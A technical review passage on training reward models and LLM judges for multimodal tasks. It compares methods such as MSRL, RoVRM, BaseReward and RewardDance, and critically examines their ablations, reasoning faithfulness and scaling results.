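*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) comes closer to testing faithfulness. It keeps the model's reasoning, shuffles the multiple-choice options, and checks whether the model still picks the same answer. If the reasoning determines the choice, shuffling should make no difference. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy but weakened the agreement between reasoning and answer. Also rewarding agreement raised average accuracy by a further 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 on mathematics. A developer could test a pairwise judge similarly by swapping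 the two answers and renaming them in the rationale.

Evaluation can also account for contradictions. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) uses a stricter accuracy measure that counts a correct answer only if a judge model finds that the reasoning supports it.

### What a right verdict shows about the reasoning

Even when the reasoning doesn't contradict the verdict, a correct verdict is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound, because the judge may have guessed between the two answers. If a judge reasons soundly to the labelled answer on 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right on 60% + 20% = 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses. With the same split on mathematics problems where a guess succeeds once in a thousand tries, guesses would make up less than 0.1% of the correct answers.

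*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a text example. A user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that the human expert preferred. The larger model, o3, pointed out that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name, while o3-mini praised the winner's emojis and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the expert's four points, and o3-mini's matched none.

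*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measures how often this happens on text pairs with human critiques. Critiques were flawed in 26% of right verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. A critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from the human one, so these figures may include some sound critiques that made different points. On mathematics problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

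### Rewarding the reasons themselves

Wang, Liu and colleagues used the reasons that annotators gave in HelpSteer3, the dataset of human preferences for text. They split these reasons into separate points, had the judge list its reasons before its verdict, and used another model to match the two lists. The reward is the verdict score, 0 or 1, multiplied by a score for the reasons, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. A correct verdict with no matching reasons therefore gets a reward of 0.

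They compared this with training on the verdict alone:

| Measure | Before training (%) | Verdict reward only (%) | Verdict and reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8 | 62.0 | 0.05 |

Training on the verdict alone made the judge's reasons worse. The verdict reward rose almost equally in both runs, so a developer watching only that reward would have missed the decline.

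Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts. Average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The training differed only in its reward, so this is a good comparison. However, the annotators' reasons contain far more information than the labels, and the extra information may explain the gain. On creative writing, which other annotators had labelled, the judge recovered only 1.4 points more of the human reasons than before training.

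When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* likewise gives credit for a critique only when the verdict is right. Its full method averages 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 62.8% when wrong verdicts can also earn this credit and 61.6% with no reward for critiques. (The original gives 64.8% for the full method, which does not match its seven scores.)

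Few datasets include human critiques. Rewarding critiques where human ones were available, and only verdicts for the other pairs, worked worse than rewarding only verdicts for every pair. The developers therefore trained a second model to predict the critique reward for pairs without human critiques, and kept updating it as the judge changed. At 7 billion parameters, the full method made each training step take 26% longer.

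Asking a model directly whether a critique is sound is less reliable than having it compare the critique's main points with a human critique. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly and 86% when it made the comparison.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, turn human critiques into a checklist. One model, trained on 12,000 pairs with critiques, learns to list the points that a good critique of any pair should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, a right verdict earns a bonus proportional to

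2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique with three points matched, one missing and one incorrect scores 6/9, or 0.67. An incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one, which discourages the judge from inventing faults.

The checklist also helps when every verdict in a group is wrong, which would otherwise give GRPO no learning signal. The judge receives the points that one of its critiques missed and tries again without being given the right answer. A successful retry replaces the original output. The checklist may still hint at the winner, so some retries may succeed because of the hint. Li and colleagues report gains over both verdict-only and critique-based training on seven text benchmarks with two backbones.

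### Bounding boxes in place of explanations

For images, a program can check some of a judge's reasons without a second model. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) trains a judge to decide whether an image matches a prompt. If the judge answers "False", it must also draw a bounding box (a rectangle) around the error. If the prompt is for a blue hat and the image shows a green one, the box should surround the hat.

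The check uses intersection over union (IoU), the area where the judge's box and the correct box overlap divided by the total area they cover. A box passes if its IoU is at least 0.6. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, overlap on 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67 and the box passes. With a shift of 30 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.54 and the box fails. A judge that guesses "False" is unlikely to also draw a box that passes.

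Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared boxes with written explanations, which another model checked against a reference. Their abstract says that boxes outperform text, but the accuracies on ViVerBench, a test of visual verification, are almost equal:

| Backbone | Before training (%) | Written explanations (%) | Boxes (%) | Boxes as a separate task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B | 65.0 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
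| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.4 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 68.0 |

The clearer advantage of boxes is speed. Scoring a box took 0.021 milliseconds, compared with 20.2 for an explanation, and each training step took about a fifth less time with boxes. The comparison doesn't include a model trained for the same 80 steps on verdicts alone, so it doesn't show how much boxes or explanations improved the verdicts.

The last column of the table comes from a change in how the judge earns the box reward. At first, the judge earned it only when its verdict was right, much as R1-Reward does with its consistency reward. If the verdict is right with probability p, the judge loses the box reward on a share 1 − p of its attempts, which makes the training signal weaker and noisier. So the developers copied the mismatched images into a separate task in which the judge only locates the error. This task has no verdict to contradict,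 and a program can check each box exactly. That may be why removing the correctness condition helped here but hurt the text judges.

Learning to locate errors improved the Qwen3-VL judge's boxes much more than its verdicts on whether an image contained an error. On 200 real photographs kept out of training, the share of errors it located correctly rose from 32.5% to 60.5% with the conditional reward and to 72.5% with the separate task. Its overall verdict accuracy rose by less than three points.

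Boxes help most when an error has a clear location. When the OmniVerifier-7B judge was trained with the separate task, its score on counting rose from 52.7% to 71.0%. Its score fell from 72.8% to 58.9% on robotics and from 59.6% to 53.5% on one physics category.

The method also needs a correct box for every mismatched image. Zhang, Liu and colleagues got these boxes by altering prompts or erasing objects, so they knew where each error was. A preference between two pictures of a monk among broken statues may depend on style or mood, which a box can't mark.

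## Training on text first, then captions, then images and video

The image and video judges described so far learned mostly from labelled pairs about images and video, which are scarce. In *MSRL*, a March 2026 paper that appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR, Wang and colleagues train the judge mostly on text instead.

They reason that much of judging has little to do with sight. A judge has to detect when an answer misses the point of the question or claims more than the evidence supports, whether the evidence is a photograph or a paragraph. This skill is hard to carry over from text to images because picking the picture that fits a prompt is a different task from picking the better reply to a chat message, and because the judge gets images instead of words. Training on captions in place of the images lets the judge learn the new tasks while the input is still text. Cross-modal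 knowledge distillation (CMKD) then transfers the skill from captions to images.

| Step | Training data | Method | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, cold start | 40,000 pairs with written reasons | Supervised fine-tuning | Text |
| Stage 1, reinforcement learning | 400,000 pairs with labels only | GRPO | Text |
| Stage 2, caption training | 19,442 multimodal pairs, plus some text pairs | GRPO | Captions |
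| Stage 2, CMKD | Rationales the judge wrote from captions | Supervised fine-tuning | Images and videos |
| Stage 3 | 20,038 multimodal pairs | GRPO | Images and videos |

Wang and colleagues illustrate the data with simplified records on their code page. Two of these records together make a pair that is easy to follow through the training stages. The pair has a photograph of a kayaker, the question "What is the attire of the kayaker?", and the answers "Yellow" and "Black formal suit", with "Yellow" labeled as the better answer.

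### Stage 1: learning to judge text

The kayaker pair needs a picture, so the judge trains on text-only pairs first. In one, the prompt is to explain why regular exercise is important for mental health. Answer A mentions stress, mood and sleep, while answer B says only that exercise is good. The judge should write that A is more specific and then choose it.

The cold start trains the judge for three epochs on HelpSteer3 pairs and the annotators' reasons. GRPO then samples eight outputs for each of the 400,000 other pairs, with the usual reward for format and verdict. One pass over these pairs generates 3.2 million rationales, 20 times as many as a pass over 20,000 multimodal pairs.

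The vision encoder and projector stay frozen in this stage, since text doesn't pass through them. But the language model's weights change, so text training may make it worse at using the image vectors from the projector. Wang and colleagues unfreeze the encoder and projector in the later stages, which lets the whole network readjust.

### Where the text pairs come from

The 400,000 pairs came from a collection that Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) assembled in *GRAM-R²*. It has about a million labelled pairs from six public sources, including PKU-SafeRLHF for safety and CodeUltraFeedback for code. The pairs came without rationales, and *GRAM-R²* aimed to add them without paying people to write them.

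They first trained a "preference-proving" model on 40,500 HelpSteer3 examples. This model reads a pair together with its label and writes a justification for the label. Explaining a known choice is easier than making one, so a small training set was enough. They sampled several justifications for each pair and ranked them by

score = −log P(justification | pair, label) / log P(justification).

Both logarithms are negative, so the score is too, and a score nearer zero is better. Suppose a justification that discusses details of the two answers has a log-probability of −40 given the pair and −100 without it. Its score is −0.40. A stock remark that one answer is clearer might have log-probabilities of −30 and −33, for a score of −0.91. Given the pair, the stock remark is more probable than the detailed justification, but it ranks lower because it would suit almost any pair.

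They trained a judge on the million pairs with these justifications, then used it to label 1.5 million unlabelled pairs built from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, in three rounds of 500,000. In each round, the judge labelled the new pairs by majority vote and discarded the doubtful ones, the preference-proving model wrote justifications for the labels, and they retrained the judge on all the data gathered so far. Finally, they fine-tuned the judge on HelpSteer3.

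The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, a text benchmark. A bare-label judge trained on the same labelled pairs scored 79.2%, and a scoring model scored 76.0%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasons, because the judge also learned from the unlabelled pairs and from human feedback. The gains of 6.9 and 10.1 points that Wang and colleagues highlight are for the judge with 16 votes per pair.

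*MSRL* uses the labels from this collection but not the justifications. As their reason, Wang and colleagues report that, in their experience, large-scale supervised training on justifications improved a multimodal judge's generalization less than reinforcement learning did. They give no figures for this. A plausible explanation is that a justification written to fit a known label teaches the judge how to defend a verdict, whereas GRPO requires it to reach the verdict itself.

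### Stage 2: captions in place of images

The multimodal pairs come from six public datasets and cover all four kinds of judging. For stage 2, GPT-5 wrote a caption for every image and video. Each generation pair has two candidates to caption, so the 19,442 pairs need about 29,600 captions.

In this stage, the judge reads the question about the kayaker, the two answers and the caption "A man in a yellow raincoat is kayaking on rough water." The caption contains the information needed to answer the question, so the judge can pick the better answer with the same kind of reading it practised in stage 1.

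Captions can also omit the detail that decides the answer. If GPT-5 had left out the raincoat, the judge could only rely on what kayakers usually wear. GRPO would still reward every output that chose "Yellow", including any that falsely attributed the colour to the caption. Training on such captions could therefore teach the judge to invent evidence.

Stage 2 also adds a reward of 0.2 for naming the task, such as image understanding, before the rationale. This raises the maximum reward to 2.2. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so this small bonus can have a large effect when nothing else differs. Suppose all eight outputs choose "Yellow" in the right format but one names the wrong task. Seven get 2.2 and one gets 2.0. The output that named the wrong task then has an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only output with the wrong verdict.

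This bonus probably stops mattering early in training. The final instructions differ for each task and describe it in their opening lines, so the judge can identify the task from them. Once every output names the task correctly, the bonus cancels out. Wang and colleagues do not report a version without it.

Finally, they mix some text pairs from stage 1 into the caption training, one for every five caption pairs, or about 3,900 text pairs for the 19,442 caption pairs. This technique, called experience replay, is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one.

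### CMKD step by step

After caption training, the judge can compare answers using a description of the image. CMKD teaches it to compare them using only the image. The steps for the kayaker pair are as follows.

1. The judge reads the question, the caption and both answers, and writes eight rationales with verdicts. Suppose six choose "Yellow" and two choose "Black formal suit".
2. The majority verdict, "Yellow", becomes the label, and the two rationales that disagree with it drop out.
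3. A program removes rationales in the wrong format. Suppose it removes one, leaving five.
4. The rationale with the highest confidence, presumably the one to which the judge gave the highest probability, becomes the training example.
5. The judge now gets the photograph in place of the caption. It learns by supervised fine-tuning to write GPT-5's caption and then the chosen rationale.

The loss for the last step is

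loss = −log P(caption, rationale | image, question, both answers),

which splits into two terms:

loss = −log P(caption | image, question, both answers) − log P(rationale | caption, image, question, both answers).

The first term trains the judge to describe images the way GPT-5 does, and the second trains it to write a rationale it was already likely to write after reading the caption. The judge therefore has more to learn from the first term, and CMKD may work largely by improving the judge's captions. Training a version of the judge to write only the captions would test this.

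The majority vote in step 2 replaces the preference label. This would let a developer run CMKD on unlabelled pairs, which helps when labels are scarce. On labelled pairs, however, checking the verdict against the label would be safer, as in UnifiedReward-Think's rejection sampling. If most of the eight rationales are wrong, step 2 discards the right ones, and step 4 picks the most confident wrong one.

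### Stage 3: real images and videos

In the last stage, GRPO runs on pairs with the original images and videos. For the kayaker pair, the judge receives the photograph, names the task, writes its own caption, comments on both answers, compares them and gives a verdict. The reward covers the format, the task and the verdict, and nothing checks the caption. (The main paper cites the formula for the label-token loss here, evidently by mistake, since the released script runs GRPO. The supplement also calls CMKD "Stage 3", while the main paper puts it in stage 2.)

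The 20,038 stage 3 pairs are a new sample from the same six datasets. They include 8,000 image-understanding pairs, compared with 5,000 in stage 2, but 2,343 video-understanding pairs, compared with 4,323. Together, the two stages therefore use between 22,501 and 39,480 different labelled pairs. If the baselines in *MSRL* trained only on the stage 3 pairs, the full method had more multimodal labels than they did, as well as more text.

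Since the judge writes a caption first, it may judge the caption instead of the image. In the output Wang and colleagues print for the picture of a monk among shattered statues, the judge captioned image B as "a vast, ruined stone thoroughfare". It later said that B met the prompt better because it showed a ruined stone thoroughfare, which the prompt doesn't mention. The judge had confused its own caption with the request, and the paper's explanation of the example repeats the error.

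In the same output, a suggested improvement to image B is "mentioning" the otherworldly hues, which makes sense for a written answer but not for a picture. In another example, about a video of drummers, the judge's rationale calls for an answer to include more information "from the video caption", which the judge had just generated. These patterns probably come from training on text and captions. They make the rationales less reliable as explanations, but they don't make the verdicts wrong.

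### What each stage contributes

Wang and colleagues removed one part of the training at a time from the 8-billion-parameter judge and tested each version on VL-RewardBench:

| Version | General (%) | Hallucination (%) | Reasoning (%) | Average (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 | – |
| Without stage 1 | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 7.1 |
| Without caption training | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 74.3 | 1.6 |
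| Without CMKD | 72.4 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 2.5 |
| Without stage 3 | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 3.3 |

We need the size of each category to tell which of these losses exceed sampling error, and the average doesn't reveal it because it weights all three equally. *BaseReward* (Zhang et al.) lists category scores and overall accuracy for several models. The figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are consistent with a benchmark of roughly 180 general, 740 hallucination and 330 reasoning pairs.

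All the versions were tested on the same pairs, so only the pairs that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If these make up a share q of each category, chance can move the difference between two averages by about

1.96 × √[(q/9) × (1/180 + 1/740 + 1/330)]

in either direction, at the usual 95% level. With q = 20%, a reasonable guess for two versions of the same model, this is 2.9 points.

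By this standard, the losses without stage 1 and without stage 3 are larger than chance would explain, but the losses without CMKD and without caption training are not. The loss without stage 1 exceeds the margin for any value of q, since even q = 100% gives a margin of only 6.5 points. The loss without stage 3 exceeds the margin if q is below about 26%, and the loss without CMKD would exceed it only if q were below 15%. For caption training, q would have to be below 6%, which is unlikely for two separately trained judges. These margins account only for the choice of test pairs. Each version has one reported result, so differences between training runs add more uncertainty.

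The version without stage 1 also skipped the cold start, so its large loss has two possible causes. Zhang and colleagues found that R1-Reward trained poorly without a cold start, so some of the 7.1 points may come from the 40,000 written examples rather than the 400,000 labelled pairs. A version that kept the cold start and skipped only the reinforcement learning on text would separate the two effects.

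Stage 1 helps most on general questions, where removing it lowers accuracy by 12.7 points, compared with 4.8 on hallucination and 4.0 on reasoning. General questions are the smallest category, so each pair there counts about four times as much towards the average as a hallucination pair. If every pair counted equally, the category sizes above imply that removing stage 1 would lower accuracy by about 5.7 points instead of 7.1.

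*VL-RewardBench* (2024) takes its general questions from the VLFeedback and WildVision datasets, with preference labels from AI models and people. Training on text may help with these questions because annotators look for similar things in any chat answer, such as a clear structure or the right amount of detail. Checking an answer against an image is a different skill, which hallucination pairs test more directly.

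Without stage 1, the method averages 68.8%, only 2.2 points above the matched bare-label judge, and the gap would be less than one point over all pairs. Captions, CMKD and reinforcement learning on real images therefore seem to bring little benefit unless the text training comes first.

The results without stage 3 are harder to interpret. The judge trained without it still beats the bare-label judge by a wide margin, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge acquires most of its reasoning ability in the earlier stages. But this version had already trained on 19,442 labelled multimodal pairs in caption form and had seen real images during CMKD. Its score shows that captions can replace images in much of the training. Showing that text can replace multimodal labels would require results from a judge that stopped training after stage 1, which the table doesn't include.

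The stages also partly replace one another. The full method adds 23.2 points to the 52.7% average of the untrained backbone, InternVL3.5-8B, but the four losses add up to only 14.5 points. One likely reason is that the caption stage and stage 3 both train on labelled multimodal pairs, so a judge trained without one still gets similar training from the other.

### Replay, and a test without images

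To choose how much text to mix into the caption stage, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 caption the images in VL-RewardBench and tested the judge on the captions alone:

| Caption pairs to text pairs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Captions only | 74.6 |
| 1 to 1 | 73.8 |
| 2 to 1 | 74.2 |
| 4 to 1 | 75.5 |
| 5 to 1 | 75.2 |

The paper says that training on captions alone leads to "clear degradation". Captions alone score lower than the 4-to-1 and 5-to-1 mixtures, but higher than the other two. All the scores are within 1.7 points of each other, and chance can move a single score on 1,247 pairs by about 2.4 points, so the table doesn't show that replay helps. The supplement recommends 4 to 1 while the main experiments use 5 to 1, but this hardly matters because the two results differ by about four pairs.

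The test also doesn't measure forgetting very well, because it uses only captioned images, while replay is supposed to protect the judge's skill with ordinary text pairs. Testing each version on a text benchmark before and after stage 2 would show whether the judge forgets anything and whether replay prevents it.

The more surprising result is how well the judge does without images. It scores 75.5% from captions, and the fully trained judge scores 75.9% from the images themselves. (The caption result is labelled only "accuracy", so the two may not be averaged in the same way.)

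One explanation is that many of the benchmark's pairs may not require the image, because they depend on facts that any good description includes or on differences that a reader can notice from the two answers alone. The other is that GPT-5 recognizes what is in the images and describes it well in its captions. Testing the judge with neither image nor caption would help to separate these explanations. A score well above 50% would mean that the judge can predict many of the labels from the answers alone, while a score near 50% would mean that it relies on the captions.

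If captions supply the evidence, *MSRL* depends heavily on GPT-5, a proprietary model. GPT-5 writes the captions used as evidence in stage 2 and those the judge learns to imitate in CMKD. Wang and colleagues are right that the method needs no new preference labels, but it needs a strong captioner. They report no results with captions from an open model or from the backbone. Buying captions is probably still much easier than collecting careful human judgements, but a developer who can't train a model on GPT-5's output has no evidence that a weaker captioner would work.

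### The same three steps with a scoring model

*RoVRM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this order of training before *MSRL*, using it for a discriminative scoring model. The model was trained on text pairs, then on pairs with captions in place of images, and finally on pairs with real images. GPT-4o-mini wrote the captions, except where human-written ones were available.

The reward model was tested by using its scores to improve LLaVA-1.5-7B through best-of-8 selection and through reinforcement learning. GPT-4 scored the resulting answers on LLaVA-Bench. MM-Instruct measured how often they beat answers from a larger LLaVA model.

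| Reward model's training | LLaVA-Bench, best-of-8 | LLaVA-Bench, reinforcement learning | MM-Instruct, best-of-8 (%) | MM-Instruct, reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 66.7 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Images only | 73.6 | 72.8 | 57.7 | 51.1 |
| Captions, then images | 71.3 | 73.0 | 59.5 | 51.9 |
| Text, then images | 78.0 | 76.1 | 54.8 | 55.6 |
| Text, captions, then images | 82.0 | 78.3 | 61.9 | 58.7 |

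The pattern resembles the one in *MSRL*. Adding captions without text training does not consistently improve on images alone. Text training helps in three of the four columns even without captions, and using all three phases works best in all four. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, so a gap of a few points on it means little, but a human comparison is consistent with the overall result. Over both test sets, evaluators preferred the answers picked with the three-phase model in 60 cases and those picked with the images-only model in 35, with 64 ties.

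The text training also reduced the need for image pairs. The three-phase model did about as well with 5,000 of them as the images-only model did with 83,000. It did worse with none, especially as a reward for reinforcement learning, so text alone was not enough, at least for this older scoring model. The stage ablation in *MSRL* does not include a condition without image pairs.

The two projects differ most in how they choose text pairs. *MSRL* takes its 400,000 pairs at random. Wang and colleagues had over 340,000 pairs available for *RoVRM* but did better with 20,000 than with 40,000. They calculated how each pair would change the model's weights and kept the pairs whose effect was most like that of the captioned pairs in the next phase. They measured likeness by optimal transport, the least total movement needed to turn one set of values into another. They chose the captioned pairs in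 the same way, to match the image pairs. On LLaVA-Bench with best-of-8, this selection scored 82.0, compared with 80.6 for all the data and 77.2 for random selection.

### Scoring models trained only on text

*BaseReward* gives more direct evidence of transfer, because Zhang and colleagues trained scoring models on separate datasets, some of which contain only text. The table shows the three multimodal datasets that worked well and four of the text-only datasets.

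| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench (%) | Its hallucination pairs (%) | Multimodal RewardBench (%) | Its visual question pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V, with images | 83,000 | 73.2 | 92.4 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| MMPR, with images | 2 million | 78.7 | 95.5 | 69.8 | 84.0 |
| R1-Reward data, with images | 200,000 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 61.7 to 67.9 | 84.1 |
| Olmo-2, text | 378,000 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 71.4 | 85.6 |
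| Tulu-3, text | 65,000 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 70.1 | 83.0 |
| UltraFeedback, clearest pairs, text | 63,000 | 56.1 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 85.8 |
| Mixed smaller sets, text | 63,000 | 65.6 | 61.6 | 71.4 | 83.8 |

The models trained on text had no images in their preference training data, yet they did as well as the others on visual questions. An untrained bare-label judge with the same backbone gets 77.7% on these pairs, so text training seems to have improved on the backbone's existing ability. On Multimodal RewardBench as a whole, models trained on three of the four text datasets scored higher than those trained on any multimodal dataset. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of safety and mathematics material in the text data.

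Text training transfers poorly to the hallucination pairs. The text-trained models score between 57.6% and 62.6% on them, close to the untrained judge's 58.3%, while models trained with images score 78.4% or more. Apparently, a model can learn what makes an answer good from text, but it needs training on images to learn to catch false statements about them.

The paper's tables give different Multimodal RewardBench averages for the model trained on R1-Reward data, so the table here shows the range. For all four text datasets, the printed reasoning score on VL-RewardBench equals the mean of the other two categories, to within rounding. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the table here omits the reasoning scores, and its averages come from the paper's summary of overall results.

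The amount of text mattered less than its source. A model trained on 300,000 UltraFeedback pairs scored only one point higher on VL-RewardBench than the model trained on the 63,000 pairs with the largest difference in quality. A model trained on SHP, a text dataset with 348,000 pairs, scored 35.9%, well below chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such datasets lack variety or quality.

Both *RoVRM* and *BaseReward* used scoring models, so transfer from text does not depend on written reasoning.

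Transfer from images to text looks weaker. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four text datasets and another on those four plus three multimodal ones. The image data did not improve results on text benchmarks, and language models without vision did better than either version after training on the same text. They therefore recommend training a separate reward model for text and choosing between the two models according to the input.

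## Adding text data, model size and repeated sampling

Developers can make a judge more accurate by training it on more text, starting from a larger model, or sampling several verdicts on each pair. More text increases the compute needed for training but not for use, while a larger model increases both. Repeated sampling needs no further training but multiplies the compute needed for each verdict.

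### Text data at four model sizes

In *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues trained judges from InternVL3.5 models with 1, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and plotted their accuracy on VL-RewardBench against the amount of text data used in the first stage. They report that their method beat both baselines at every size and that larger models gained more from the text data.

The paper's tables give exact scores only for the judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table below shows how many points the full method gained over each baseline.

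| Test | Over bare label, 4B | Over bare label, 8B | Over scoring model, 4B | Over scoring model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 9.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Average of four image-generation and video tests | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 7.3 |

The larger model's gain over the bare-label judge was no bigger than the smaller model's. Its gain was bigger only over the scoring model, which improved less when the backbone doubled in size. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of adding text data.

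Testing four sizes from one model family can show that the method works over a 14-fold range, but with so few points, a benefit that keeps growing is hard to distinguish from one that is starting to level off. If two versions disagree on about 20% of pairs, as assumed for the stage comparisons, the gains at two sizes would have to differ by about 4 points on VL-RewardBench to be distinguishable from chance. The benchmark also covers only answers about images, so the curves don't measure performance on generated images or video.

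A developer also couldn't extend the curves far with the same collection of text pairs, because it has only about 2.5 times as many pairs as the method used.

Wang and colleagues also compared 5,000 with 20,000 multimodal pairs in the last stage. They found substantial gains with 5,000 and concluded that extra multimodal data brings diminishing returns. This is plausible, but the comparison was unlikely to show anything else. Removing the last stage lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's score by only 3.3 points, so the extra 15,000 pairs could add at most that much, unless training on 5,000 was worse than skipping the stage.

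The caption stage also uses labelled multimodal pairs, so a developer testing how few pairs the method needs would have to reduce both sets.

### Larger judges of generated images and video

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) scaled a generative reward model from 1 to 26 billion parameters. The model takes a prompt, two images and a list of criteria, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes", meaning that image 2 is better than image 1.

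They used each size of reward model to train two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and Seedream-3.0. Human evaluators then checked whether the images matched the 240 prompts, which gave a score out of 100. In a separate test, a version of the reward model that rates one image at a time guided Seedream-3.0 by dropping the less promising images partway through generation, without changing the generator's weights.

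| Measure | No reward model | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs (%) | – | 64.7 | 69.4 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| Accuracy on pairs from public datasets (%) | – | 69.1 | 69.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 80.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev after training | 67.0 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Seedream-3.0 after training | 74.1 | 74.9 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 84.8 |
| Seedream-3.0, guided during generation | 74.1 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 80.5 |

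The largest reward model was the most accurate and led to the best images, but accuracy did not rise steadily with model size. On the held-out pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model was 4 points less accurate than the model half its size. With 2,500 test pairs, that drop is too large to be explained by chance in which pairs were chosen.

The benefit of a larger reward model also depended on the generator. The smallest reward model gave FLUX.1-dev more than half of its total gain, but gave Seedream-3.0 less than a tenth of its gain. Enlarging the reward model from 8 to 26 billion parameters added 3.2 points for Seedream-3.0 and 1.8 points for a version of that generator about one-fifth the size.

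The trend was the same for video. Evaluators compared videos made before and after training, and the score is the share of comparisons that the videos made after training won minus the share they lost. For videos made from text, the score rose from 28% with the smallest reward model to 49% with the largest. For videos made from a starting image, it rose from 29% to 47%.

For Seedream-3.0, the quality of the trained generator has a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on the public datasets and 0.82 with accuracy on held-out pairs from Wu and colleagues' own data. For FLUX.1-dev, the correlation is higher with the held-out pairs, at 0.88 compared with 0.75 for the public datasets. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the public datasets is the better predictor, but five models are too few to establish this.

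Training the 8-billion-parameter reward model on written rationales raised its Seedream-3.0 score from 81.6 to 83.6, nearly two-thirds of the gain from more than tripling the model's size. The model gives "yes" or "no" before the rationale, so it can stop after one token when it supplies rewards, and the rationales then add computation only during training.

### Larger scoring models

In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues varied the backbone of a discriminative model and concluded that larger backbones bring diminishing returns. They recommend models under 10 billion parameters to developers with limited computing power.

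| Backbone | VL-RewardBench (%) | Multimodal RewardBench (%) | MM-RLHF-RewardBench (%) | Two text benchmarks, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 1B | 67.0 | 52.7 | 77.8 | 65.0 |
| InternVL3, 2B | 73.8 | 66.4 | 83.0 | 70.7 |
| InternVL3, 8B | 74.8 | 67.7 | 83.7 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 71.1 | 66.2 | 91.8 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 79.8 | 67.1 | 93.5 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 82.8 | 70.5 | 92.9 | 69.1 |

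The InternVL3 results support them. Quadrupling the backbone from 2 to 8 billion parameters added about one point on each multimodal benchmark.

The Qwen results are less clear. Zhang and colleagues' multimodal average rises by only 0.9 points between 7 and 32 billion parameters, but it includes MM-RLHF-RewardBench twice, as ordinary accuracy and as strict accuracy. That benchmark has 170 pairs from 46 questions, and the larger model got one fewer pair right on the first measure and one fewer question right on the second. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 3.0 and 3.4 points on the two bigger benchmarks.

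These results don't contradict *RewardDance*, where the largest improvement in accuracy on the public datasets came above 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested only one model above that size, and their models judged answers about images, whereas *RewardDance* judges generated images. *RewardDance* compares scores with generated verdicts only at 2 and 8 billion parameters, so we can't tell whether generating verdicts makes better use of a large backbone.

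Size helped more with text. In both families, the largest model averaged 6.1 points more than the next largest on the text benchmarks.

### Why fifteen votes add so little

Wang and colleagues tested majority voting with 16 verdicts per pair for the *MSRL* judge, and Zhang and colleagues used 15 for R1-Reward.

| Judge and test | One verdict (%) | With voting (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
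| MSRL 4B, VL-RewardBench | 69.7 | 71.1 | 1.4 |
| MSRL 8B, VL-RewardBench | 75.9 | 77.5 | 1.6 |
| MSRL 8B, Multimodal RewardBench | 80.5 | 81.3 | 0.8 |
| R1-Reward, VL-RewardBench, overall | 71.9 | 76.5 | 4.5 |
| R1-Reward, Multimodal RewardBench | 82.2 | 83.3 | 1.1 |
| R1-Reward, MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 80.6 | 86.5 | 5.9 |

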